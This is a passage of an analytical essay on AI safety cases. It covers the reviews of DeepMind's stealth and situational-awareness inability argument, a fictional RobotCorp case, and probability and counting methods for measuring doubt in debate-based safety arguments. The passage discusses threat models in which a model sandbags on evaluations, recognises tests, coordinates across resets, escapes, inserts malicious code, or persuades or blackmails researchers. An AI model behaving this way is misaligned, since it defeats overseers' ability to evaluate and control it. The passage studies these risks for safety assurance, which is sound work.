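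The list marks none of the 20 defeaters as resolved. In the notation of eliminative argumentation, the review moved the case from 0|10 to 0|20, so the case already had 10 unresolved defeaters before the review. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted these defeaters as residual doubts, but they found no estimate of the risks or explanation of why they were acceptable.

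The reviewers also found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, in which the model has to realise that it must edit a configuration file to finish its work. They therefore counted about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model can't reliably do these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities in deployment. The same gap exists between mathematics and research proposals for the simulated judge.

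One of DeepMind's premises is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The case cites "threat modelling and examples" in support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of unsupported assertions. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a bad software release.

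The second example doesn't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which they supplied because DeepMind gave none. Their threshold is a loss above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Both examples were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's paragraph is about sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike case refutes the premise as written and shows that a disastrous change can get through ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything.

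It is hard to say how much Assurance 2.0 contributed. The team had studied the method the week before, and after the first unstructured reading they had collectively noticed many of the problems that the later analysis elaborated. The more experienced members noticed more. Bloomfield also helped invent the method, so the finding that the case departs from its conventions matters less than the defeaters, which readers can judge without accepting those conventions.

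The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or meant it as research. The case's purpose matters for complaints about missing paperwork, such as a record of hazards, but it doesn't affect the logic of its argument.

### The "or" in the argument

DeepMind's argument has this form:

1. To cause severe harm, the model needs both stealth and situational awareness.
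2. The model lacks stealth or it lacks situational awareness.
3. So the model cannot cause severe harm.

The argument is valid because, if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it. The reviewers still recommend changing the "or" to an "and", so that the case would have to show the model lacks both. One reason is that guidance for the notation discourages arguments built on "or", because a reader often needs both subclaims to be confident enough.

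Their more important reason is that they doubt the first premise. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find everything it needs to know in its prompt. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or do harm openly if the people around it approve. If either ability is enough for severe harm, then a model that lacks only one of them is still dangerous. So the fault lies in the "both" of the first premise, and the "or" in the second is wrong only because of it. Replacing the "or" on its own would leave a false premise in the argument. The repaired version has to change both lines:

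1. To cause severe harm, the model needs stealth or situational awareness.
2. The model lacks stealth and it lacks situational awareness.
3. So the model cannot cause severe harm.

This version is harder to support because both sets of tests now have to succeed. With the original "or", the conclusion would still follow if one set failed. That gave less protection than it seemed to, because both sets measure behaviour on artificial tasks, and a model that deliberately underperformed could appear harmless on both.

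Even the repaired first premise may be false. Another of the reviewers' defeaters is that leaked passwords or overly broad permissions could give a model what it would otherwise need situational awareness to get. A model that writes more code than anyone has time to read may not need stealth either. If a model with neither ability could still cause severe harm, no test for these abilities can establish safety, and the developer has to argue from its controls instead.

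### A second team inherits the argument

The later case study, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, tried this with a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and which wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. Its safety claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

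RobotCorp couldn't adopt DeepMind's case unchanged. Its financial threshold is a hundredth of the $1 billion in the reviewers' definition, so a model that is harmless by the reviewers' standard might not be by RobotCorp's. DeepMind's argument also relied on DeepMind's own oversight, which doesn't come with the model. The team therefore kept the inability argument as only one of three lines of defence against sabotaged product code. The second is a set of physical limits on the robot that no software can override, and the third is a set of checks that should catch harmful code before it enters the product.

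The team withdrew the side-claim that oversight works as well on AI as on humans, because the claim lacked evidence and AI systems differ from people in speed and volume of output. It kept the side-claim in the document, marked as withdrawn, so that later readers can see what changed. The flaw in the argument's logic remains. In the new version, harm requires both abilities and the model "does not have both". Logically, this means no more than the old "or", although in ordinary English it could mean that the model lacks both. The team lists the doubt about the first premise as a defeater and intends to drop the inability argument from the next version.

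Its table lists 18 defeaters: 11 attack the inability argument, 4 the controls and 3 the overall structure. Only one no longer applies, because the team withdrew the side-claim it attacked. Someone keeping an i|n score could count that defeater as eliminated and write 1|18, or remove it along with the side-claim and write 0|17.

The table also rates how serious each doubt is for the whole case, in line with Hawkins and colleagues' advice to ask how much the rest of the argument depends on a point. It rates the possibility that the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour as high for the inability argument but irrelevant to the controls. This ranking is sensible if the controls work, but some of the low ratings depend on code checks that RobotCorp hasn't yet built or tested. The document marks the evidence for those checks "to be gathered".

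Working with the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. This doubt has a high rating and no remedy, and the team says that neither more evidence nor better arguments can resolve it. The team did not get as far as assessing residual doubt, and instead changed the decision that the case supports. It no longer argues that the agent is safe to deploy, only that RobotCorp could argue this later if the planned controls succeed. The managers have to decide whether to pay for that work.

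### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues also object to where alignment researchers start, which affects how all these doubts should be recorded. In established practice, they write, engineers first identify hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, and try to eliminate or reduce the risk. The safety case then reports on that work. Alignment researchers have mostly started from a dangerous capability or a training method. Feakins and colleagues surveyed 13 documents, including the debate sketch, and none of the research among them had been through formal peer review.

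The argument between evidence and claim seems to be missing partly because of the notation. Hawkins and colleagues also attach evidence directly to a claim in their diagrams, but they mark the link with an assurance claim point that leads to the justification. Assurance 2.0 puts a side-claim on the link instead. Either method is fine, but if a case uses neither, readers have to guess why the evidence supports the claim.

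The point about hazards is harder to answer, because the debate sketch defers the threat modelling needed to show that its list of harms is complete. That is reasonable for a document meant to find research problems, but not for a decision to deploy. Similarly, the RobotCorp team was surprised that DeepMind's argument named two necessary abilities without first listing the routes to harm, and it organised its own case around such routes.

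Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written afterwards to confirm a decision. Their reply defends safety cases as their inventors intended them, but it doesn't show that a developer under commercial pressure will use them that way. An outside reviewer who starts by trying to show that the system is unsafe, as Barrett and Bloomfield's team did, gives some protection against such misuse.

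For the doubts that remain, Feakins and colleagues want a named risk owner who either accepts them or pays for more work. In British practice, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest that this principle also helps with existential catastrophe, where the severity seems infinite, but it is not clear that it does. If the harm is unlimited, no cost is disproportionate, so the owner could never stop under this principle. Somebody would first have to put a limit on the severity or choose an acceptable probability.

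Starting from hazards would also show that the simulated judge example does not justify requiring the judge to be right on 99% of subclaims. RobotCorp lists the same problem as a defeater for its own target of 1 in 10,000. To set the figure for the judge, the developers would have to work out which false verdicts could lead to harmful research and how many of those the rest of the system could tolerate. Until they do, eliminating every doubt that the judge meets the 99% requirement would not show that it is accurate enough.

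## Combining the doubts into confidence in the safety claim

Unlike the i|n score, probabilities can give doubts different weights. If the research agent's developers could say how likely each step in their trace is to be true, they could calculate how confident to be in the safety claim, though the result would depend on how they combined the probabilities.

### Adams's bound

The philosopher Ernest Adams recognised the basic rule in the 1960s. Call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, u. As Adams and Levine put the theorem, the uncertainty of a deductively sound inference's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. If A₁ to Aₙ together entail C, then

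u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

Because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. So u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is at most the sum of the separate uncertainties, because the sum counts each case once for every premise that is false in it.

Edgington (1995) illustrates this in *The Logic of Uncertainty* with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. They stand for premises that are 90% and 80% probable, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. A conclusion that follows from the two premises is therefore at least 70% probable.

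The bound works only for valid arguments. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. You must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are playing tennis, the same two probabilities set no minimum on how sure you must be that Mary will beat Sue, because Mary could lose to Sue even if she beats John and John beats Sue. Likewise, if a trace is missing a side-claim, the theorem puts no limit on the developers' doubt about the conclusion, however sure they are of the steps they wrote down.

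A valid argument with many premises can have a false conclusion even when each premise is almost certainly true. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that they will all lose is false. Each premise has an uncertainty of one in a million, so the uncertainties add up to 1, and the bound on the conclusion's uncertainty gives no assurance.

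The theorem also concerns how probable the premises are, which is different from how much the evidence favours them. Rushby gives the example of a card drawn from a shuffled pack. Learning that the card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still 1/2. So a developer needs a probability for the step itself, because evidence that favours a step may not favour everything the step entails.

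### Sum, product and weakest link

The sum rule subtracts all the uncertainties from 1. The product rule multiplies the probabilities of the premises, which is correct if the premises are independent. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest probability. The first two columns of results below follow Rushby's examples.

| Premises | Sum | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
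| A hundred at 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| Nine at 99% and one at 50% | 41% | 46% | 50% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |

The sum rule gives the lowest possible probability that all the premises are true. It is exact if no two premises can be false together. The weakest-link rule gives the highest possible probability, and it is exact only if the least certain premise is false whenever any other is. A developer who uses the weakest-link rule therefore makes a strong assumption about how the doubts overlap, the most favourable one possible. Multiplying the premises' probabilities always gives a value between the two.

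The range of possible values widens as premises are added. With ten premises at 99% each, it runs from 90% to 99%, and with a hundred, from 0% to 99%. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes a similar effect in several common forms of inference, where more specific information leads to less precise conclusions.

Rushby concludes from his figures that the weakest link dominates, so a developer who has to save effort should accept slightly weaker evidence everywhere rather than much weaker evidence in one place. However, his two examples contain different amounts of doubt. The uncertainties add up to 0.59 with one premise at 50%, but only to 0.5 with ten at 95%. If we spread the 0.59 evenly over ten premises, the sum rule still gives 41%, because it depends only on the total. The product rises from 46% to 54%, so the advice has some support if the premises are independent.

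### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues applied the sum and product rules to the seven-day claim from their cyberattack case. The claim has three subclaims, each of which depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence. Another side-claim joins the subclaims, for a total of seven components.

To illustrate the method, they assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the evidence, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to the side-claims attached to it, and 0.8 to the joining side-claim. The product of all seven is 0.17. The uncertainties (one minus each probability) add up to 1.5, so the sum rule gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which they round up to 0.

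They then asked how probable the components would have to be for 95% confidence in the claim, if all seven were equally probable. The sum rule requires

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 0.9929,

and the product rule requires

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927.

Either way, each of the seven components needs to be about 99.3% certain for overall confidence to reach 95%. These components are only a small part of a cyber-misuse case, and 95% may be too low for a serious risk. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for any of the seven, since some are predictions about what people will do, such as the subclaim that executives would really switch off a profitable model within a day.

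To get probabilities for such predictions, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise. Their experts were 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned to 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

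They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's forecasts, meaning they were closer to how often the events happened. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber-misuse case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for developers having an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, a probability of 19%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to deal with most of these defeaters. They made up the probabilities for the seven components instead of using the panel.

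Running the panel ten times gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. But fifty instances of one model probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The panel also tended to give less extreme probabilities than the forecasting site, which is a drawback when a safety case depends on whether a component is 99.3% certain. A test with 100 questions is too small to check such a probability, because a panel that gave 99.3% every time would be wrong about 0.7 times if it were well calibrated and about twice if its true accuracy were 98%.

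Barrett and colleagues also caution that the subclaims aren't fully independent, because the same staff and budget may serve all three activities in the seven-day claim. They add that both rules assume the claim needs every component and that all components matter equally. A more thorough case also tends to score lower because it has more components. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to correct for this, but the adjustments are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such calculations mainly for less critical systems.

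The sum rule's lower bound doesn't require the doubts to be independent, because the proof above doesn't use that assumption. Barrett and colleagues are mistaken in cautioning that this bound assumes independence too. The sum rule is therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how the doubts are related.

### Doubt about an argument for a very small number

So far, the conclusion has been either true or false. A safety claim may also contain a probability, for example that the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm this year. Doubt about the argument is then in addition to that 1 in 1,000 chance.

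Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance of a catastrophe that the argument wrongly ruled unlikely is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument.

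The same formula gives a bound when nobody knows what happens if the argument fails. Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail whenever she is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most

x + (1 − x)y = x + y − xy.

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, the bound is 0.05095. A theorem that reduced y to zero would lower it only to 0.05, while halving x, the assessor's doubt, would lower it to about 0.026. At this level of doubt, work on the bridging assumptions can lower the bound far more than a tighter theorem can.

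Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, treat such doubt as inevitable because we can rarely be certain that a claim about safety or reliability is true. Ord and his co-authors give some idea of how large it is. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where people have every reason to be careful, about 1–2% of doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues think it is not unreasonable to give risk analysts a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake in each simple calculation.

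"Probing the Improbable" separates the doubt into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For the debate trace, the theory question might be whether argument by subclaims leads to the truth, the model question whether the research agent's training resembles the game in the theorem, and the calculation question whether the proof is right. The proof of the theorem's first version failed, so even a "proved" step should carry some doubt. That doubt should be counted only once for the two rows that rest on the theorem.

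A flaw in the argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated when the estimate is moderate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be far too low and only slightly too high. The effect therefore matters mainly for claims of very low risk, which are also the claims that developers would like a theorem to support.

The x + y − xy bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a developer can improve on it by limiting the harm that follows if the argument fails. If the agent had a 2% chance of causing serious harm in that case, the overall probability would be 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001, or just under 0.002. For ARC's imaginary assistant, whose yearly risk must stay below 1 in 1,000, a 5% doubt about the estimate would be acceptable only if a catastrophe were less than 2% likely when the estimate is wrong. Support for that 2% would have to come from something independent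 of the estimate, such as containment or monitoring.

Safe operation can also reduce the doubt. Rushby describes how airlines introduce a new type of aircraft. The first few planes need only enough assurance to cover their first months of flying, and their record then supports operating a larger fleet. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument for a system is unsound, and that the system would in that case fail once in 1,000 runs on average. If the system never fails when the argument is sound, 1,000 runs without a failure reduce the chance that the argument is unsound from 5% to about 1.9%.

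This calculation assumes that a faulty system is as likely to fail in the first run as in any later one. That is reasonable for many software faults but would be wrong for an AI agent that behaves well until it can do serious damage. A good record would therefore reduce doubt about the agent's competence much faster than doubt about its intentions.

### An invented calculation for the debate sketch

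The debate sketch has four key claims. The probabilities below are invented, and generous given how many steps in the trace are unresolved. The calculation also assumes that the four claims together are enough for safety.

| Key claim | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium (C2.1) | 90% |
| In any such equilibrium, the agent makes few errors (C2.2) | 95% |
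| The error rate does not grow in deployment (C2.3) | 95% |
| The setting can tolerate that many errors (C1.2) | 90% |

The uncertainties add up to 0.30, so the safety claim is at least 70% probable. If the four claims are independent, they are all true with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 73%. The weakest-link rule gives 90%.

Now suppose there is a 4% chance that human experts share a bias about research proposals and that the simulated judge has learnt it. This single fault could make three of the claims false, because the agent would make many errors, retraining on debates with the same judge would not correct them, and a checker trained with that judge would let false papers through.

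If the 4% is already part of the doubt about each of the three claims, the doubts overlap, and the probability that all four claims are true rises:

0.96 × (0.95/0.96)² × (0.90/0.96) × 0.90 = 0.79.

The fractions here are the probabilities of the three claims when there is no bias. A shared cause has made the safety claim more probable, because the argument needs all four claims and fails less often when several of them fail together than when each fails on a different occasion.

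More often, the assessor considers each claim separately and overlooks the shared cause. Her figures then apply only if there is no bias, and the correct result is 0.96 × 0.73, or 70%. A tracer can avoid this mistake by giving "experts share no bias about research proposals" its own row and stating the other probabilities assuming it is true.

Suppose the four claims, if true, would limit the chance of serious harm to 1 in 1,000 a year. If the claims are independent, x is 0.27, and the bound on the overall chance of harm is also about 0.27. The argument therefore can't rule out a risk of that size. This doesn't mean the agent has a 27% chance of doing serious harm, since it might well be harmless even if one of the claims is false. For the four claims to give 95% confidence under the sum rule, each would have to be almost 99% probable.

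### When a second argument helps

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt, whereas an extra premise in an existing argument can only add to it. Safety engineers call the combination of arguments a multi-legged argument. Suppose two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and either one, if sound, would establish that the probability of failure is at most 0.001. If the soundness of one is independent of the other, the probability that both are unsound is 0.0025. The upper bound on the probability of failure then falls from 0.05095 with one argument to about 0.0035 with both.

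For this to work, each leg has to support the whole claim by itself. In the debate sketch, the claim that the agent makes few errors and the claim that the datacentre can tolerate those errors form a single leg, because the argument needs both. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding a separate argument based on an understanding of the agent's internals, which could supply a second leg if it established safety without relying on debate.

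The assumption of independence is itself open to doubt. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, study a system with two software channels, whose failures an assessor can't assume with certainty to be independent. They base their bounds on the assessor's probability that the channels are no worse than independent. The same idea works for arguments. If she is 90% sure that the two arguments are no worse than independent, and otherwise assumes that they always fail together, the chance that both are unsound is at most

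0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00725.

More than two thirds of this comes from her doubt about independence. A third argument with the same possible flaw would do little to reduce it.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes how Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian belief network to explore how much confidence an additional type of evidence provides. Such a network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which and a table of probabilities for each.

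Rushby discusses a network with two legs, testing and formal verification. Both depend on the specification of what the system should do. Testers derive their oracle (the means of deciding whether a result is right) from it, and verifiers check the system against it. In his example, the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the system has a 99% chance of being correct and the oracle has a 95% chance. If it is wrong, these chances fall to 50% and 2%. A correct system always passes testing with a correct oracle and passes half the time with an incorrect one. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with an incorrect one.

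On these figures, the system has about a 1.5% chance of being incorrect before testing and a 0.2% chance after it passes. A wrong specification accounts for a third of the doubt before testing and about 70% of the doubt that remains. Formal verification is poorly suited to removing doubt about the specification, because a system that follows a wrong specification will pass. An argument that didn't use the specification, such as one based on a long trial with real users, would reduce this doubt more.

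Barrett and colleagues give a formula for this. If C is the claim and E₁ the evidence already in hand, new evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of C by

P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The gain is largest when E₂ would be surprising after E₁ alone but expected if C were also true. Suppose the developers of the simulated judge have finished one mathematics trial and are 95% sure that a second would go just as well. Success in the second trial can then multiply the probability that the judge is accurate by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If they give a trial on past experiments only a 60% chance of going well, success in that trial could multiply the probability by up to 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

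Debate training and tests of the agent's behaviour may share a flaw too, since the agent could hold back in both. An argument based on the agent's internals might not have this flaw, although it would have others.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Graydon and Holloway of NASA investigated whether proposed methods for calculating confidence give results that people could rely on when deciding whether to put a system into service. They found twelve techniques in fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian belief networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence.

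For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' example. They then changed it to see whether the technique could produce an implausible result, keeping the inventors' weights and rules wherever possible. They found such results for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three papers, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that wasn't suited to variation.

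Some of the results are striking:

- An argument covered 21 hazards. When the evidence about one of them changed from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still accepted the argument.
- Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.08.
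- In another technique, confidence that engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%.
- A questionnaire rated a list of hazards as highly trustworthy although two hopelessly incompetent engineers had written and checked it. They had worked independently and attended the training, which was what the questions asked about.
- In one system the worst failures were extremely rare, and in another they were the most common. A belief network rated the two as equally safe, because it considered how often failures happen separately from how bad they are.

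Adams's bound avoids the first of these mistakes. If the argument needs all 21 hazards to be under control and one of them probably isn't, the sum rule gives a low figure however good the other evidence is. Techniques that average the evidence let strong support for one premise make up for missing support for another. The sum and product rules make the second mistake, because their results depend on how finely someone divides the hazards.

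The evidence for the techniques was thin. Only two had been assessed empirically. In one experiment, 31 students judged arguments and later repeated the task. The technique's results differed from their judgements by about as much as the students' two sets of judgements differed from each other, but the experimenters had used the same students' judgements to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but they gave this opinion after a presentation, and nobody had measured the technique's accuracy.

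Graydon and Holloway also consider the reply that the counterexamples are unusual and the techniques work well in ordinary cases. This may be true, but showing it would take experiments with typical analysts and typical arguments. A defender might also object to the weights in the counterexamples, but these mostly came from the inventors' own papers. Another reply is that somebody has to decide whether a system is safe enough, and a systematic calculation is better than none. Graydon and Holloway answer that a systematic method can be systematically wrong, and that a number may be worse than a verbal judgement when neither has a record of accuracy, because readers tend to trust the number more.

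Their answer is a persuasive objection to using the final figure to approve a system, but a weaker one to using the arithmetic to find out what an argument requires. The requirement that seven components each be about 99.3% certain doesn't depend on anybody's estimate of those components, and it means that moderate confidence in each will not be enough. The x + y − xy bound is useful in the same way. Rushby, who is more optimistic about probability than Graydon and Holloway, also thinks the value of belief networks is in exploring how different kinds of evidence contribute, because their input probabilities are hard to obtain.

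Comparing doubts is another reasonable use. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving a doubt about detecting attacks would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while resolving one about switching off the model would raise it only to 0.20. They suggest scoring each doubt by adding this gain to the probability that the doubt is justified and dividing the sum by the effort of investigating it, then ranking the doubts by score. For the first doubt, the gain is 0.08 and the probability is 0.75, so the gain hardly affects the score. They recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, which seems essential here.

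Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any future technique. First, different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Second, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores. Third, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The language-model panel's agreement with itself is only a start on the first test, which a method that always answered "medium" would also pass. The third test needs a long record of safety cases and accidents, which will be hard to compile even in established industries, because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential.

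## Why the number of unproven steps depends on how they are counted

A developer who distrusts invented probabilities could count unproven steps instead, but the count can change a great deal depending on where the writer of a trace decides one step ends and the next begins. The debate table has 21 rows, two of which have proofs, leaving 19 unproven steps between the theorem and the safety claim. A rival training method whose trace had only eight would look much closer to supporting a safety case, even if the difference came from how the steps were divided.

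### Seven counts of one argument

The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues offers several things to count.

| What to count | Number | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions beyond low stakes | 3 | The main research problems |
| Key claims | 4 | The parts of the argument at its top level |
| Areas for further research | 5 | A research agenda |
| Labelled defeaters | 12 | Doubts that somebody noticed and named |
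| Items of evidence | 15 | Support in hand or hoped for, including two proofs and two blank boxes |
| Unproven rows in the debate table | 19 | The lowest-level steps, including two conditions from the theorem |
| Labelled claims | 27 | Claims at every level |

The three key assumptions are exploration guarantees, a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Each is a problem to solve, however many rows it takes up in a trace. "No obfuscated arguments" was a single assumption in 2025. The July 2026 theorem split it into one proved row and two open ones, provability and stability, so the number of open assumptions rose even though the argument had improved.

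The 27 claims overlap. The claim that the simulated judges are competent (C4.5), for example, appears alongside the two claims that make it up, one about human judges (C5.1) and one about the model that imitates them (C5.2). Leaving out the eight claims that Buhl and colleagues divide further brings the number down to 19. (The table also has 19 unproven rows, but only because it adds two conditions and has two proofs.)

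Fifteen of these 19 lowest-level claims have an item of evidence. The other four concern malicious code, escape, the copy that answers questions, and the use of both copies together. They have no evidence because nobody has developed those parts of the argument. Counting only the evidence items that are not proofs gives 13, which makes the sketch look shorter because parts of it are missing.

The number of defeaters can mislead in the same way. Three of the twelve are about training, five about argument by subclaims and its judges, and four about the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues describe the lack of exploration guarantees as a major gap and have no evidence for stability, yet they label no defeater for either. A step with no defeaters may be sound, or nobody may have examined it closely.

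### Changing the number without changing the argument

Any trace can be written so that it has exactly one unproven step. For example, the safety claim follows from the debate theorem and the premise "If this theorem is true, the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes", and only that premise lacks a proof. The same method works with any proven theorem, even Pythagoras's. The low count is worthless because the one unproven premise now contains everything that is difficult to establish.

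Less extreme changes are harder to spot. A tracer could merge the rows on malicious code and escape into "the agent can do harm only through false research", which would reduce 19 to 18. Or she could divide a row, and logic sets no limit on how often she does this. Any statement A is equivalent to the pair "A or B" and "A or not B", whatever B is. "The agent cannot escape" therefore means the same as these two statements together:

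- Either the agent cannot escape or it is raining.
- Either the agent cannot escape or it is not raining.

Nobody would write a trace like this, but it shows that there is no smallest premise to use as a unit. The two halves can't both be false, so their uncertainties add up to that of the original, and Adams's sum doesn't change. In practice, a tracer who judges the halves separately may give each one the full uncertainty of the original. If she is 98% sure that the judge is accurate and writes one row for weekdays and one for weekends, she will probably put 98% in both, which doubles the total uncertainty from 2% to 4%.

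Some rows cover an unknown number of problems. "The three threats are the only ones" (C2X.1) is a single row, as is "M has no other important problem" (C4X.1). After Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can leak information through its choice among correct arguments, the trace gained a row for that problem. That problem had previously fallen under a catch-all row, which was too optimistic. Listing it separately raises the count to 20, so a tracer who wants a low count has a reason to leave problems in catch-all rows.

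The row for the copy that answers questions (C0.1) stands for a whole argument. Buhl and colleagues expect the first three key claims of that argument to be nearly the same as the research agent's, but the fourth would have to address other dangers. This copy might persuade or blackmail researchers, give them misleading advice, or make them worse at their jobs because they rely on it too much. Writing out the full argument would add several rows without making anything less safe.

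The number of unproven steps also depends on the safety claim. If the developers never deploy the question-answering copy, two rows drop out and the count falls from 19 to 17. In the forum version of the sketch, Buhl and colleagues presented the three key assumptions differently, as what debate needs to provide "a full outer alignment solution". Outer alignment means that training rewards the behaviour the developers want. The safety case has to show more than that, so those three assumptions are not comparable with the 19 steps for the whole case.

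Barrett and colleagues describe this as a choice between two strategies. A developer can either claim that a system poses no cyber risk and accept low confidence in the argument, or claim that the probability of harm above a given number of dollars or deaths is at most a given percentage, and perhaps have more confidence. But the more modest claim doesn't always need fewer steps. Buhl and colleagues state their claims as true or false for simplicity, and say that a real case should preferably use probabilities. A probabilistic case might need premises about the likely range of the error rate and of the number of bad actions that sabotage requires.

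Steps also differ greatly in difficulty, but each defeater adds one to the total. Two of the twelve defeaters concern the rule that the developers reset the datacentre after each run. One is that the developers might not follow the deployment rules, which regular outside inspections could largely prevent. The other is that the agent might coordinate its runs despite the resets. It could interfere with the resetting, or different runs might coordinate without exchanging messages because the same model makes the decisions in each. No inspection would settle whether the runs could coordinate in this second way.

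Finally, a second independent argument for the same conclusion increases the number of unproven steps even though it reduces doubt about the conclusion. A case with two such arguments, each with five unproven steps, has ten in total but is stronger than it would be with either argument alone.

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for getting exploration guarantees, including training a model to predict how much more reward further exploration would bring and experimenting with models deliberately built to hold back. A tracer who counted each idea separately, instead of counting all six as one unproven step, would add five to the total, although one idea that worked might be enough.

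### When a count is exact

Software that checks proofs can count gaps exactly. In Lean, the proof checker that Irving used, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and build on the unproved statement. Lean prints a warning for each theorem that contains such a gap. A separate command lists the axioms on which a finished theorem depends, which for ordinary mathematics are at most three standard ones. If the theorem relies, directly or indirectly, on a lemma that contains a "sorry", the list has one extra entry. That entry is the same regardless of the number of gaps, so the list shows whether a proof has gaps but not how many.

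Suppose a tracer wrote the debate trace in Lean, with the unproven steps as hypotheses and the safety claim as the conclusion. If Lean accepted the proof with no gaps or extra axioms, she would know that her hypotheses were enough to derive the conclusion as she had defined it. Readers of an English trace can't be sure of this. Lean would also flag any hypothesis the proof never used.

Even so, the number of hypotheses would be exact only for her version of the argument. She could define "Assumptions" as the conjunction of all 19 and restate the theorem with one hypothesis, and the proof would still check in Lean. The number of gaps also doesn't measure progress. If a mathematician replaces one difficult gap with a proof that relies on three easy, unproved lemmas, she is closer to a complete proof, but the count has risen from one to three.

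### How people fill the same gap

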